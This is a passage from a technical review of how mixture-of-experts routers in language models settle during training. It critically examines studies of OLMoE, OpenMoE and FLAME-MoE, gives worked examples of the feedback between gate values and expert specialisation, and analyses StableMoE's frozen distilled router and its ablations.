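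In experiments by Jha and colleagues on models with between 8 and 256 experts per layer, routing was only slightly more stable with fewer experts. They attribute this to the smaller number of alternatives, and part of the difference comes from chance agreement. Two random routers pick the same top expert 12.5 per cent of the time with eight experts, but 0.4 per cent of the time with 256. The effect of expert size is uncertain. They report slightly more stability with larger experts in one caption, and slightly less at the end of training in another.

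### Does the balance between experts settle at the same time?

An expert's share of the load can stay constant while the tokens routed to it change. If the shares change on a fixed text, some tokens must have moved between experts. Load measurements can therefore reveal some changes in routing, but they cannot prove that it has settled.

Mouzouni (2026), in *Three Phases of Expert Routing*, measured how evenly the load was spread at 20 OLMoE checkpoints and six OpenMoE checkpoints. The method treats routing as a congestion game, a model from game theory in which an option becomes less attractive as more players choose it. For each expert $i$, Mouzouni estimates a quality $q_i$ from the router's scores and records the observed share of the load $\mu_i$. The predicted share is

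$$\hat{\mu}_i = \frac{e^{q_i - \gamma \mu_i}}{\sum_j e^{q_j - \gamma \mu_j}}$$

The congestion coefficient $\gamma$ is the value that brings the predicted shares closest to the observed ones. Suppose a layer has four experts, one with a quality of 1 and three with a quality of 0. Without congestion, the first expert would receive 48 per cent of the load. If it receives 40 per cent and the others 20 per cent each, $\gamma$ is about 1.5. If it receives only 30 per cent and the others split the rest equally, $\gamma$ is about 11. A high coefficient means the load is much more even than the estimated qualities alone would produce.

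In OLMoE, the coefficient rose, stayed roughly level and then fell:

| Training steps | Share of training | Congestion coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.4% | 13.7 |
| 30,000–40,000 | 2.5–3.3% | 36–39 |
| 100,000–400,000 | 8–33% | 24–28 |
| 500,000 | 41% | 22.2 |
| End (about 1.22 million) | 100% | 8.5 |

Mouzouni interprets this as a shift in priorities, in which the router first learns to balance the load, then keeps it balanced while the experts specialise, and finally gives up some balance to send tokens to better-suited experts. The first stage has good support, because the normalised entropy of the routing, which equals 1 when all experts are equally busy, rose from 0.923 to 0.974 over the first 35,000 steps. This is equivalent to going from dividing tokens equally among about 46 of a layer's 64 experts to dividing them equally among about 57. Saturation in OLMoE had already reached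 up to 60 per cent before most of this rise. Many selections were therefore in place while the load was still becoming more even, and some of the remaining ones must have changed to even it out.

The evidence for the later phases is weaker. Mouzouni cites a fall in the spread of the experts' estimated qualities, from 2.41 to 2.25, as evidence that they specialise during the middle phase. But a smaller spread means that the experts' average scores have become more alike, and Mouzouni describes a much larger fall in the same quantity during the first phase as experts "converging". In the last phase, the coefficient falls by more than half, while entropy declines only from 0.980 to 0.974. The load is nearly as even at the end of training as in the middle, so the fall in the coefficient reflects a change in how the load relates to the router's scores more than a change in how evenly the experts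 share the work.

Mouzouni acknowledges that the congestion model predicts the load on new text no better than an ordinary softmax with an adjustable temperature (errors of 0.199 and 0.200), so the coefficient is best treated as a summary of the data. The OLMoE sample is also small, with only 673 tokens across 50 texts. With eight selections per token, each of the 64 experts receives 84 selections on average. Because the texts average about 13 tokens, they provide little evidence of how the router handles tokens with a long context. Twelve of the 16 layers showed the early rise and ten showed the later fall, while the last four never developed a measurable congestion effect.

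The OpenMoE results bear directly on the claim by Xue and colleagues. The coefficient was 0 at 200, 400 and 600 billion tokens, then rose to 3.3 at 800 billion and 35.6 at a trillion, before falling to 27.3 at 1.1 trillion. Entropy rose from 0.925 at 600 billion tokens to 0.969 at a trillion. Mouzouni presents this as a replication of the pattern in OLMoE, but the increase spans the switch in data and training task at 780 billion tokens and comes much later than in OLMoE, where the coefficient peaked between 125 and 167 billion tokens. The switch is at least as likely to have caused the increase as a general law of router training.

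If the same texts went through every checkpoint, the change in entropy also means that some tokens moved to different experts around the switch. The two frequent tokens "ed" and "an" could have kept their experts while others moved, so their plots are weak evidence for the broader claim that routing in OpenMoE stayed fixed through the switch. Repeating the plots for a few thousand token IDs, including rare ones and ones typical of code, would show how many changed experts.

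### How early is "early"?

The table shows the first checkpoint at which each study measured routing. Token counts and percentages are approximate, and the last model has a range because the length of its run is uncertain.

| Study and model | Measure | First checkpoint | Main result | Meaning of "early" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues, OpenMoE | Expert distribution of two token IDs | 200 billion tokens (18% of training) | Almost complete overlap between checkpoints | Before the first released checkpoint; the warm-up date is an inference |
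| Muennighoff and colleagues, OLMoE | Saturation, top eight experts | 20 billion tokens (0.4%) | Up to 60%, then up to 80% at 40% of training | Over half of the final selections in the most settled layers within the first half per cent |
| Kang and colleagues, largest FLAME-MoE | Saturation, one to eight experts | 2.3 billion tokens (10%) | Over 70% in most layers by the midpoint | A steep rise in the first few thousand of 11,029 steps |
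| Mouzouni, OLMoE | Load balance | 20 billion tokens (0.4%) | Peak at 2.5–3.3% of training, long decline from about 33% | Only the initial rise is early |
| Mouzouni, OpenMoE | Load balance | 200 billion tokens (18%) | No measurable effect until after 600 billion tokens | Not early |
| Jha and colleagues, 80 million active parameters | Same top expert as 200 steps before | 0.1–0.2 billion tokens (5–13%) | 60% at step 400, over 90% in the second half | Within a few hundred steps |

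Three of the studies followed individual token occurrences, and their models in the table cover token counts that hardly overlap. The smallest models of Jha and colleagues finished training at 1.6 billion tokens, before FLAME-MoE's first checkpoint at 2.3 billion. FLAME-MoE finished at 23.1 billion, just after OLMoE's first checkpoint. In all three studies, routing changed quickly at first and more slowly later, even though token counts that were late in one run were very early in another.

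This matters most when comparing FLAME-MoE and OLMoE, which both have 64 experts per layer and use a similar number of parameters per token. FLAME-MoE's saturation at 23.1 billion tokens is 100 per cent by definition, because its training ends there. At almost the same token count, even OLMoE's most settled layers had only about 60 per cent of their final selections. If Kang and colleagues had trained FLAME-MoE to five trillion tokens, a large share of the selections now counted as final would probably have changed, and its early checkpoints would have had lower saturation.

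## Why would routing settle early?

The main explanation for the fast start and slow finish is the same feedback loop that can make a router overuse a few experts, except that here it acts separately on each kind of token. An expert that is slightly better on certain tokens receives more of them and improves on them faster than the other experts, until sending those tokens elsewhere would noticeably increase the prediction error. Sparse selection may also contribute, because the router gets no feedback on whether an expert it did not select would have done better.

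### How a small lead grows

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization*, analyse a simplified layer in which every expert makes its own prediction. The layer's loss is the average of the experts' losses, weighted by their gate values:

$$L = \sum_e p_e \ell_e$$

Here $p_e$ is the gate value of expert $e$, and $\ell_e$ is the loss if that expert alone processed the token. Raising the score $s_e$ raises $p_e$ and lowers every other gate value:

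$$\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial s_e} = p_j\left(\mathbb{1}[j=e] - p_e\right)$$

The bracketed indicator is 1 if $j$ and $e$ are the same expert and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by $\ell_j$ and adding up over all experts gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_e} = p_e \ell_e - p_e \sum_j p_j \ell_j = p_e(\ell_e - L)$$

Training moves each score against its gradient, so an expert's score rises when its loss is below the weighted average and falls when it is above.

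Suppose two experts, A and B, have equal scores and losses of 2.0 and 1.9 on some kind of token. The average loss is 1.95, so the score gradients are 0.025 for A and −0.025 for B. With a step size of 10, A's score falls by 0.25 and B's rises by 0.25, which gives B a gate value of 0.62. The experts learn at the same time. In this mixture, the gradient for an expert's parameters is proportional to its gate value, so suppose each update lowers an expert's loss by 0.1 times its gate value.

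| Updates | Gate value of B | Loss of A | Loss of B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.000 | 1.900 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 1.950 | 1.850 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 1.912 | 1.788 | 0.124 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1.885 | 1.715 | 0.170 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 1.866 | 1.634 | 0.232 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 1.854 | 1.546 | 0.308 |

B's lead has tripled, although both experts learn equally well from the same amount of training. If the losses had stayed at 2.0 and 1.9, B's gate value would still have reached 0.88 after five updates, but moving a token to A would raise the loss by only 0.1. Because the experts learned, the move raises it by 0.31. A growing gap like this could explain why OpenMoE kept routing "ed" and "an" to the same experts when the training task changed.

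A low gate value also makes recovery slow. With two experts, each score's gradient is the difference in loss multiplied by both gate values, so it shrinks as either gate value approaches zero. Suppose the data change and A becomes the better expert, with a loss lower than the other's by a constant 0.1. At the same step size, A needs about 54 updates to climb from a gate value of 0.01 to 0.5, and about 500 from 0.001. In *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026) prove that recovery time in the two-expert case is roughly inversely proportional to the starting gate value. With more experts, recovery can be much faster if those with the most weight also have the highest losses.

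A small lead does not always grow. Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, studies two experts whose scores rise by an amount $a$ when the router selects them and decay at a rate $\gamma$. With a softmax temperature $T$, which sets how sharply the gate values respond to the scores, equal use is stable as long as $a$ is no more than $2\gamma T$. Above that threshold, one expert ends up with most of the tokens. If $\gamma$ and $T$ are both 1 and $a$ is 3, its share is about 93 per cent. A tiny bias at the start can decide which expert this is, but reversing the outcome later takes a constant bias of about 0.42 in the other direction. The model describes each expert's total load. Extending it to a particular kind of token assumes that the scores for that token rise and decay in the same way.

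The loop also needs an initial difference to amplify. Random starting scores do not seem to provide it, since tokens in the small models of Jha and colleagues kept their first expert at about the chance rate. Token frequency is a more likely source, because common tokens dominate the first updates. In two theoretical analyses, the experts differentiate before the router sorts tokens among them. In *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning* (2022), the router then learns which cluster an input belongs to. In *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (2025), a single router update after an exploration stage sends inputs to suitable experts with high probability. Both proofs concern simplified data, and the single update is built into the training procedure that the second paper analyses. But the sequence resembles the jump from chance to 60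 per cent stability between the first two intervals in Jha and colleagues' experiments.

### Does a weak advantage lead to decisive routing?

Hu and colleagues use the gradient above to prove a theorem about decisive routing, in which one expert gets nearly all the weight. They assume that almost every token has a single best expert and that, for most tokens, this expert's loss is at least a margin $m$ below the runner-up's. They also treat the experts' losses as constant while the router updates. Under these assumptions, gradient descent raises the best expert's score unless that expert already has all the weight.

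The theorem also gives a lower bound on how often routing is decisive. Let $q$ be the largest share of tokens that may fall short of the margin, and let $G$ be the average amount by which the weighted loss $L$ exceeds the best expert's loss. The share of tokens whose best expert has a gate value of at least $1-\delta$ is then at least

$$1 - q - \frac{G}{m\delta}$$

Suppose 95 per cent of tokens have a margin of at least 0.1, and routing counts as decisive when the best expert's gate value is at least 0.9. If $G$ is 0.001, the theorem guarantees decisive routing for at least 85 per cent of tokens. If $G$ is 0.01, the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing. In the two-expert example, $G$ is 0.05 at the start.

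This part of the theorem comes close to assuming its conclusion. When the experts differ by a clear margin, the weighted loss can be very close to the best expert's loss only if that expert already has most of the weight. Hu and colleagues argue separately that training tends to shrink $G$, which is plausible but not part of the proof. The theorem supports the direction of the feedback, but it sets no timescale and allows a token's best expert to change later, so it does not predict that routing will settle early.

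A companion theorem covers the other half of the loop. If at least 95 per cent of an expert's training weight comes from tokens on which it has the advantage, and no loss can exceed 10, the expert must improve on those tokens whenever its average loss falls by more than 0.5. A language model's loss usually falls that much only early in training, so the guarantee is most useful then. But an expert is also least likely to meet the 95 per cent condition at that stage.

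Hu and colleagues also tested the loop in a model with 0.4 billion parameters by adding two loss terms. One penalises experts that respond similarly to the same token. The other rewards high gate values along consistent paths through neighbouring layers. Adding the first term strengthened the paths, and adding the second made the experts less alike. Specialisation and decisive routing can therefore reinforce each other when training encourages both. The strength of the loop without these terms is less clear, since Hu and colleagues introduced them because they think specialisation deteriorates during ordinary training.

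### What changes when a layer mixes outputs

A real layer combines the experts' outputs, and training applies a single loss to the result. An expert can therefore be useful for correcting another expert's error, even if it would do worse alone.

Suppose the ideal output is 1.0, expert A produces 0.6 and expert B produces 1.5. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.25. A router trained on the weighted average of these errors would keep shifting weight to A. A router trained on the error of the combined output would stop at about 56 per cent for A and 44 per cent for B, the mixture that produces 1.0. Routing settles in both cases, but only the first router ends up with nearly all its weight on one expert.

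Xu, Deng and Zeng prove a more general version of this result. In their model, all experts share one target, the loss is the squared error, and training can adjust each expert's output freely. If the experts learn at any positive rate, the combined output converges to the target and every expert keeps some weight. If they learn slowly, the router may first concentrate on a few of them, as it would if the experts were fixed. Real prediction errors never vanish, but the result shows that routing can stop changing because the current combination works well enough.

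With top-k routing, the loop may therefore favour a group of experts over a single expert. Experts selected together can become better in combination, and replacing one would then hurt performance even if the replacement were better on its own.

### No signal from the experts left out

In a sparse layer that applies the softmax before selection, the gradient on the score of a selected expert is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_e} = p_e \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial y} \cdot \left(E_e(h) - y\right)$$

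The dot product compares the expert's output with the layer's output $y$ and estimates whether moving towards the expert's output would reduce the loss. For an expert outside the top $k$, the gradient is only

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_e} = -p_e \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial y} \cdot y$$

The unselected expert's output is missing from this gradient, so the loop can lock in a mediocre choice. If B's loss on its tokens falls from 1.9 to 1.5 while A gets none of them, those updates give the router no signal that A could have reached 1.2 with the same training.

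*Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss* (Lv, Ma et al., 2026) describes the router as learning by trial and error, because it has no direct access to what the experts can do. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) compares expert selection to a bandit problem, in which a gambler sees only the payout of the slot machine they play. A good strategy for such problems is to try other machines occasionally. Without added noise, top-k routing does not explore in this way, because it always selects the router's highest-ranked experts.

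The router can still learn indirectly, because all tokens share one router matrix. If an expert does well on one token, training shifts the expert's row of the matrix towards that token's hidden state, which raises its score for similar tokens. Information is scarcest for kinds of tokens that an expert has never processed. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) finds that an expert and its router row both receive updates along the directions of the tokens the expert has processed. The training that makes an expert good at certain tokens therefore also shapes its scores for them.

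Some evidence suggests that routers miss better expert selections. *Beyond Routing* (2026) cites an analysis of frozen pretrained models that found selections with lower loss for the same amount of computation. Early fixation could explain why the routers didn't use those selections, but a linear router may also be too simple to identify them.

A more direct test would give the router the missing information. *ProbMoE* describes one such method, DenseMixer, which computes the router's gradient from the outputs of all experts. If the lack of this information helps make routing settle early, saturation should rise more slowly with DenseMixer than in an otherwise identical run. Methods of this kind slow training and use more memory. Lv and colleagues found that a design in which every expert partly processes each token before the best ones continue took 1.6 times as long to train and used 1.3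 times as much memory.

### What happens when researchers disturb the routing?

The feedback account implies that arbitrary rerouting should do little harm early in training and more later. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Grouter* by randomising the router's output at several points in training, with the learning rate fixed at 0.00001. At 1,000 steps, this had little effect. Later, it caused loss spikes and severe instability.

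This is good evidence that the experts become less interchangeable over time. Because the learning rate was the same at each point, larger updates cannot explain why the later disturbances did more damage. It is weaker evidence about why the router keeps its selections. Random routing sends most tokens to experts that rank far down the list, while an ordinary change of expert usually moves a token to one ranked close behind. A model that has just started training has also learned less that a disturbance could damage, so randomising the attention layers might well produce the same pattern. A better test would switch each token to its next-ranked expert and compare the damage with that from disturbing another part of the network.

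The timing is also a problem for the feedback account. If experts are still nearly interchangeable at step 1,000, the harm from rerouting can hardly be what keeps tokens with the same experts before then. In the small models of Jha and colleagues, over 75 per cent of tokens already kept their top expert between steps 400 and 600. The models differ, so the step counts may not be comparable. Running the disturbance test and measuring saturation in the same model would show whether rerouting becomes harmful before routing settles or only afterwards.

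Xu, Hu and colleagues think experts specialise once routing has stabilised. They call routing highly unstable even after extensive training, although their appendix describes it as converging to a steady state. They may call it unstable partly because they count a token as stable only if its entire set of experts is identical at neighbouring checkpoints. If a token has eight experts and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of staying, the whole set stays the same only 66 per cent of the time.

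They also found that the size of the gradients fluctuated more and more after about 3 billion tokens, which they attribute to routing errors that expose specialised experts to unfamiliar tokens. But gradient size also fluctuated in a comparison model that used a fixed table to assign experts to each token ID. Its experts never received an unfamiliar token ID, so routing errors cannot be the only cause.

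### Could something else make routing settle?

A falling learning rate probably contributes to the stability of routing at the end of training, but the early rise in stability came before the rate began to fall. Raising the learning rate again late in training could separate its effect from that of feedback. Many tokens would move to new experts and stay there if small updates were all that had kept them in place, whereas most would stay with their original experts or soon return if moving them raised the loss.

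Routing might also settle because the hidden states do. Xu, Deng and Zeng show how to split any change in the scores between the two sources. For a router matrix $W$, and leaving out the bias term that some routers have,

$$\Delta s = (W_{\text{new}} - W_{\text{old}})\,h_{\text{old}} + W_{\text{new}}\,(h_{\text{new}} - h_{\text{old}})$$

The first term comes from the router and the second from the hidden state. Calculating both at successive checkpoints would show which one stops changing when the selections do.

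The order in which layers settle is evidence that hidden states are not the whole explanation. Each layer inherits the changes in all the layers before it, so the first router should have the steadiest input and settle first. Xu, Hu and colleagues expect this order, so they copy their fixed routing from a model's first expert layer. In OLMoE and FLAME-MoE, however, the shallow layers settled last. Hu and colleagues suggest that hidden states become easier to separate with a linear function in deeper layers. If so, the gaps between expert scores may be wider there, and small changes would be less likely to alter which experts are selected.

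A related possibility, proposed in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, is that routing follows the arrangement of the hidden states and has little to do with what the experts have learned. A linear router gives similar hidden states similar scores whatever the experts do with them. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* provides some support. It replaced the learned router with one that kept a running average of the hidden states each expert had received and sent each token to the expert with the most similar average, with a correction for load. Predictions became only modestly worse, so a workable division of labour does not require the router to learn from the prediction error. This router also has a feedback loop, since each token pulls its expert's average closer, but the loop does not depend on how well the expert performs.

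Swapping the parameters of two experts during training, while leaving the router unchanged, would distinguish between these explanations. If routing is stable because of what the experts have learned, the router should gradually redirect tokens to the parameters that suit them. If the arrangement of hidden states matters more, tokens should keep going to the same expert positions while the swapped parameters adapt to them. The test would need a router gradient that uses every expert's output. Otherwise, the gradient would lack information about the outputs of unselected experts, which could keep the routing unchanged under either explanation.

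Load balancing may contribute to the early reshuffling. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* models each hidden state as a component shared by all tokens plus an individual deviation. With small scores and a simplified balancing loss, training makes the shared component add the same amount to every expert's score, so only the deviations affect the selection. A router could make most of this adjustment early. But balancing alone cannot explain why particular tokens stay with particular experts, since the penalty depends only on how many tokens each expert receives. Balancing may even delay settling. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* finds that common balancing losses update every router row, including those of unselected experts, and make the rows nearly three times as similar. More similar rows produce closer scores, so a small update can more easily change the selection.

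An experiment by Xu, Deng and Zeng shows that the router's gradient can move tokens without help from a balancing loss. They trained a six-layer model on news articles with eight experts per layer, two of which processed each token. In some runs, they removed the part of the router's gradient that distinguished a suppressed expert from a competitor on one class of articles. The suppressed expert then took longer to regain its share. The experiment tested recovery after suppression, so it does not show what fixes the initial assignments. A more direct test would compare saturation across runs with different values of $\alpha$, the weight of the balancing loss. If balancing pressure caused the early settling, the timing should change with $\alpha$. If feedback caused it, routing should settle early even when the only balancing comes from score adjustments outside the gradient.

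## How does StableMoE freeze routing, and what did freezing gain?

StableMoE, a method by Dai and colleagues, learns to route during the first tenth of training, copies the learned routing into a small separate router, and keeps that router fixed from then on. Freezing slightly improved their language models, but much of StableMoE's lead over two of the three rival methods seems to come from how it learned to route before the freeze.

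### Why a change of expert might waste training

Suppose the router sends "match" to expert 1 for the first 40 per cent of training and to expert 2 afterwards. Both experts learn from the word, but the finished model sends it only to expert 2, so much of what expert 1 learned about it goes unused. Dai and colleagues argue that such changes lower sample efficiency, which is how much a model learns from a given amount of text.

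StableMoE's fluctuation figures for BASE Layer give an upper bound on this loss. Even if every token had used only experts other than its final one until its last fluctuation, those experts would have received only about 30 per cent of selections after the first fifth of training. The share was far lower if most tokens left their final expert only briefly. These updates are not always wasted either, since an expert can use what it learns from one token on similar tokens.

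The loss probably matters most for rare tokens. A word that appears a million times can train several experts well, but one that appears a hundred times cannot. *MaskMoE* (2024) makes this argument and adds that fixed routing may hurt frequent tokens, which could benefit from more than one expert.

Freezing only the ordinary router's matrix could still let tokens move between experts, because the scores also depend on the hidden state, which keeps changing as the rest of the model learns. StableMoE therefore needs a router whose input does not depend on the rest of the model.

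### Stage 1: learning to route and copying the result

StableMoE begins with a fairly ordinary router that selects one expert per token. Dai and colleagues call the router's row $w_i$ the centroid of expert $i$. The layer weights the selected expert's output with a sigmoid gate:

$$s_i = w_i \cdot h, \qquad a = \arg\max_i s_i, \qquad y = \sigma(s_a)\,E_a(h), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

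If the expert's output reduces the prediction error, training raises the gate value by moving $w_a$ towards $h$, which also makes similar tokens more likely to be routed to that expert. The gate depends only on the selected expert's score, so the prediction error provides no gradient for the other experts' scores on that token.

A balance loss discourages uneven use. Let $A_i$ be the set of tokens in a batch that go to expert $i$, $n_i$ their number, and $\bar n$ the average number per expert:

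$$L_{\text{bal}} = \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{n_i - \bar n}{\bar n} \sum_{t \in A_i} \sigma(s_{t,i})$$

With eight tokens and four experts, $\bar n$ is 2. An expert with four tokens gets a factor of 1, so training lowers its gate values. An expert with one token gets a factor of −0.5, so training raises its gate value for that token. An expert with no tokens contributes nothing to the sum, and it can recover only if training on tokens assigned to other experts makes its score the highest for some token.

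Meanwhile, training fits the distilled router to the selections that the original router makes. The distilled router has its own embedding $d(x)$, with 50 numbers for each token ID $x$, and its own row $\hat w_i$ for each expert. Its scores and its loss are

$$\hat s_i = \hat w_i \cdot d(x), \qquad L_{\text{dis}} = -\sum_t \log \frac{e^{\hat s_{t,a_t}}}{\sum_j e^{\hat s_{t,j}}}$$

where $a_t$ is the expert that actually processed token occurrence $t$. The loss is low when the distilled router gives that expert a high probability. With a vocabulary of 50,257 entries, the extra router adds about 2.5 million parameters to a model that has 578 million.

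This router gives every occurrence of a token ID the same scores, so it cannot copy selections that depend on context. At best, it can match the proportion of the ID's occurrences that the original router sends to each expert, in which case it selects the expert that receives the most.

The stage 1 loss is the sum of the prediction, balance and distillation losses. Xu, Hu and colleagues object that optimising all three together makes training more volatile. They write the distillation loss as a divergence between the two routers' scores, which could in principle train both routers. In StableMoE, the distillation loss uses only the selected expert's index, which has no gradient, so it trains the distilled router alone. Any effect of this loss on the rest of the model would have to be indirect, for instance through a shared limit on gradient size. Xu, Hu and colleagues also object that the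 distilled router has to copy assignments that are still changing, which is true of stage 1.

### Stage 2: a fixed expert with an adjustable weight

At the end of stage 1, StableMoE freezes $d$ and $\hat w$, and the distilled router takes over the selection. The gate value still comes from the original score:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_i \hat s_i, \qquad y = \sigma(w_{\hat a} \cdot h)\,E_{\hat a}(h)$$

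Training now uses only the prediction loss and continues to update the experts, the centroids and the rest of the model. The finished model routes in the same way.

Take the two uses of "match" again, with invented scores for four experts. Suppose that by the end of stage 1 the original router sends 70 per cent of the word's occurrences to expert 2 and 30 per cent to expert 4.

| | "She struck a match" | "They lost the match" |
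|---|---|---|
| Scores of experts 1 to 4 | 0.4, 1.2, −0.5, 0.9 | 0.3, 0.7, −0.4, 1.1 |
| Stage 1: expert and gate value | Expert 2, 0.77 | Expert 4, 0.75 |
| Start of stage 2: expert and gate value | Expert 2, 0.77 | Expert 2, 0.67 |

The distilled router learns probabilities of about 0.7 and 0.3 for the two experts, and after the freeze it sends every "match" to expert 2. The sporting use no longer goes to its earlier expert and starts stage 2 with a lower gate value. Expert 2 still receives a different hidden state for each use, so it can learn to process them differently.

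In *CompeteSMoE*, Pham, Do and colleagues (2024) describe StableMoE as training only the router in the first stage and only the experts in the second. They object that the router would then be fitted to randomly initialised experts. The objection does not apply to StableMoE as Dai and colleagues published it, because the experts learn throughout the first stage.

In the base-size model, stage 1 lasted 6,000 steps, or about 3 billion tokens. The frozen assignments already grouped tokens by word class or subject. One expert received conjunctions such as "and", "or" and "when", another received numerals, and a third received "government", "country" and "law". The word fragments "ed" and "an", which Xue and colleagues tracked in OpenMoE, both went to an expert for suffixes. "Right" went to an expert for adjectives, although it is also a noun and an adverb.

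### Results on language modelling

Dai and colleagues compared StableMoE with three other sparse designs, each trained for 60,000 steps. Switch uses the learned top-1 router of Fedus and colleagues, BASE Layer assigns all the tokens in a batch to experts jointly, and Hash Layer assigns each token ID to an expert before training begins. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss per token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 19 corresponds to the average uncertainty of a choice among 19 equally likely tokens.

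| Model | Test perplexity, base size | Test perplexity, large size |
|---|---|---|
| Dense Transformer | 22.58 | 18.19 |
| Switch | 19.20 | 16.21 |
| Hash Layer | 19.25 | 15.79 |
| BASE Layer | 19.69 | 15.75 |
| StableMoE | 18.93 | 15.59 |

StableMoE came first at both sizes, but using experts at all made a much larger difference. At base size, Switch's prediction loss was 0.162 lower than the dense model's, and StableMoE lowered it by another 0.014. At large size, StableMoE's loss was 0.010 lower than BASE Layer's. A deeper dense model with as many total parameters as the base-size sparse models reached a perplexity of 17.63, but needed 3.8 times as much computation.

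StableMoE also reached a given perplexity in less training time than the other sparse models, and with 16 experts it did better than BASE Layer with 32. In translation from nine languages into English, it averaged 30.32 BLEU (a measure of overlap with reference translations), compared with 30.16 for BASE Layer.

### How much of the gain came from freezing?

These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of freezing, because the designs also differ in how they assign tokens, weight the experts' outputs and balance the load. Dai and colleagues therefore trained BASE Layer and StableMoE with and without the freeze. The figures are validation perplexities for the base-size models.

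| Router used for learning | Never frozen | Frozen after 6,000 steps | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASE Layer | 20.04 | 19.41 | 0.63 |
| StableMoE | 19.48 | 19.28 | 0.20 |

The 0.63 improvement for BASE Layer probably overstates the value of stability. BASE Layer's joint assignment can send a token to an expert other than its highest-scoring one, while the distilled router that replaces it always picks the highest-scoring expert. StableMoE's router without the freeze also picks the highest-scoring expert and uses the same sigmoid gate as BASE Layer, and it was already 0.56 better than BASE Layer. Most of the 0.63 could therefore come from dropping joint assignment.

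The 0.20 for StableMoE is a better estimate and corresponds to a loss reduction of about 0.010. It still combines several effects, because at the freeze the selected experts stop changing, context stops influencing the selection, and the balance loss is removed. Removing the balance loss could help by itself, since the model no longer has to trade prediction accuracy against even use of the experts. Training the unfrozen version without a balance loss after step 6,000 would show how much this contributes, if the load stayed reasonably even.

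Without the balance loss, nothing in stage 2 corrects an uneven load either. A token ID that makes up 5 per cent of the text would alone give its expert 1.6 times the average load in a layer with 32 experts.

An improvement of 0.20 is also small compared with how much some gaps between models changed from the validation text to the test text. Hash Layer was 0.16 better than Switch on the validation text but 0.05 worse on the test text, a change of 0.21. StableMoE's lead over Switch fell from 0.51 to 0.27. The gap between two versions of StableMoE should vary less than the gap between two separate designs, but Dai and colleagues report only one result for each setting, without repeats from different random starting points. Freezing helped both routers, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its exact size.

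### Does it help to learn for longer before freezing?

A longer stage 1 gives the original router more time to improve but leaves less time to train with stable assignments. Dai and colleagues tested three lengths. The last row of the table shows the version without a freeze. The values in the second column are based on the assumption that the linearly falling learning rate reached zero at the end of training.

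| Length of stage 1 | Share of total learning rate still to come | Validation perplexity | Improvement from freezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 steps (10%) | 84% | 19.28 | 0.20 |
| 15,000 steps (25%) | 58% | 19.34 | 0.14 |
| 30,000 steps (50%) | 26% | 19.41 | 0.07 |
| 60,000 steps (100%) | 0% | 19.48 | 0 |

The improvement is roughly proportional to how much learning remained at the freeze, as one would expect if stable assignments made each later update slightly more useful. Three runs are too few to establish the relationship, but the steady trend makes it less likely that the 0.20 is just noise.

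The results also show that learning to route for another 24,000 steps brought no benefit that outweighed the delay. This weakens the objection by Xu, Hu and colleagues about copying assignments that are still changing, at least for a router based on token IDs. If the assignments at step 6,000 had been too unsettled to copy well, waiting should have helped. Dai and colleagues suggest that word embeddings are simple enough to learn quickly.

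The best point to freeze routing could be earlier than 6,000 steps, which was the shortest stage 1 tested. It is unlikely to be the very start, because Hash Layer, which fixes its assignments from the first step, had a validation perplexity of 19.63, 0.35 higher than StableMoE's. But Hash Layer also has no adjustable gate, so this gap does not measure the value of stage 1 alone.

### Why did routers with access to context do no better?

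A distilled router can use context. Dai and colleagues also tried a convolutional network (CNN), which combines neighbouring tokens, and small Transformers, which can use more distant ones. Stage 1 lasted 15,000 steps for each router.

| Distilled router | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| Word embedding | 19.34 |
| CNN | 19.39 |
| Transformer, one layer | 19.42 |
| Transformer, two layers | 19.38 |
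| Transformer, three layers | 19.65 |

The word embedding did best, but three of the four alternatives were within 0.08 of it, too close to rank with one run each. Those three also did better than the version that was never frozen. The fourth, a three-layer Transformer, was clearly worse.

Dai and colleagues suspect that choosing one of 32 experts is too weak a training signal for a complex router. Each label carries at most five bits, but 15,000 steps provide nearly 8 billion labels, so the total is not obviously small. Two layers also did slightly better than one, so results do not get steadily worse as the router becomes more complex. The three-layer result could be due to one unlucky run.

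If a weak signal were the problem, a richer one should help contextual routers. Xu, Hu and colleagues partly test this in *Grouter*. They trained small routers to copy the full set of expert probabilities from the first expert layer of a finished model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, so the target was more detailed and fixed. They then froze each router and used it to train a new model with about a billion parameters on 10 billion tokens. The figures are validation losses, and "latent attention" is a more compact form of attention.

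| Router | With position information | Without position information |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, no attention | 3.375 | 3.359 |
| Transformer decoder, standard attention | 3.342 | 3.365 |
| Transformer decoder, latent attention | 3.335 | 3.387 |
| Transformer encoder, standard attention | 3.318 | 3.367 |
| Transformer encoder, latent attention | 3.356 | 3.360 |

All four contextual routers with position information did better than either linear router, but none without position information beat the better linear one. The encoder results need caution because an encoder normally also reads the tokens after the one it is routing, so its selections could give the model hints about the words it must predict. A decoder doesn't read later tokens, and the two decoders with position information still had losses 0.017 and 0.024 below the better linear router. These reductions are about twice what StableMoE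 gained from freezing, although the models and data differ and these are again single runs.

The explanation therefore has some support, but the test changed several things at once. The contextual routing copied from the finished model may also have been better than what StableMoE's original router had learned after 15,000 steps.

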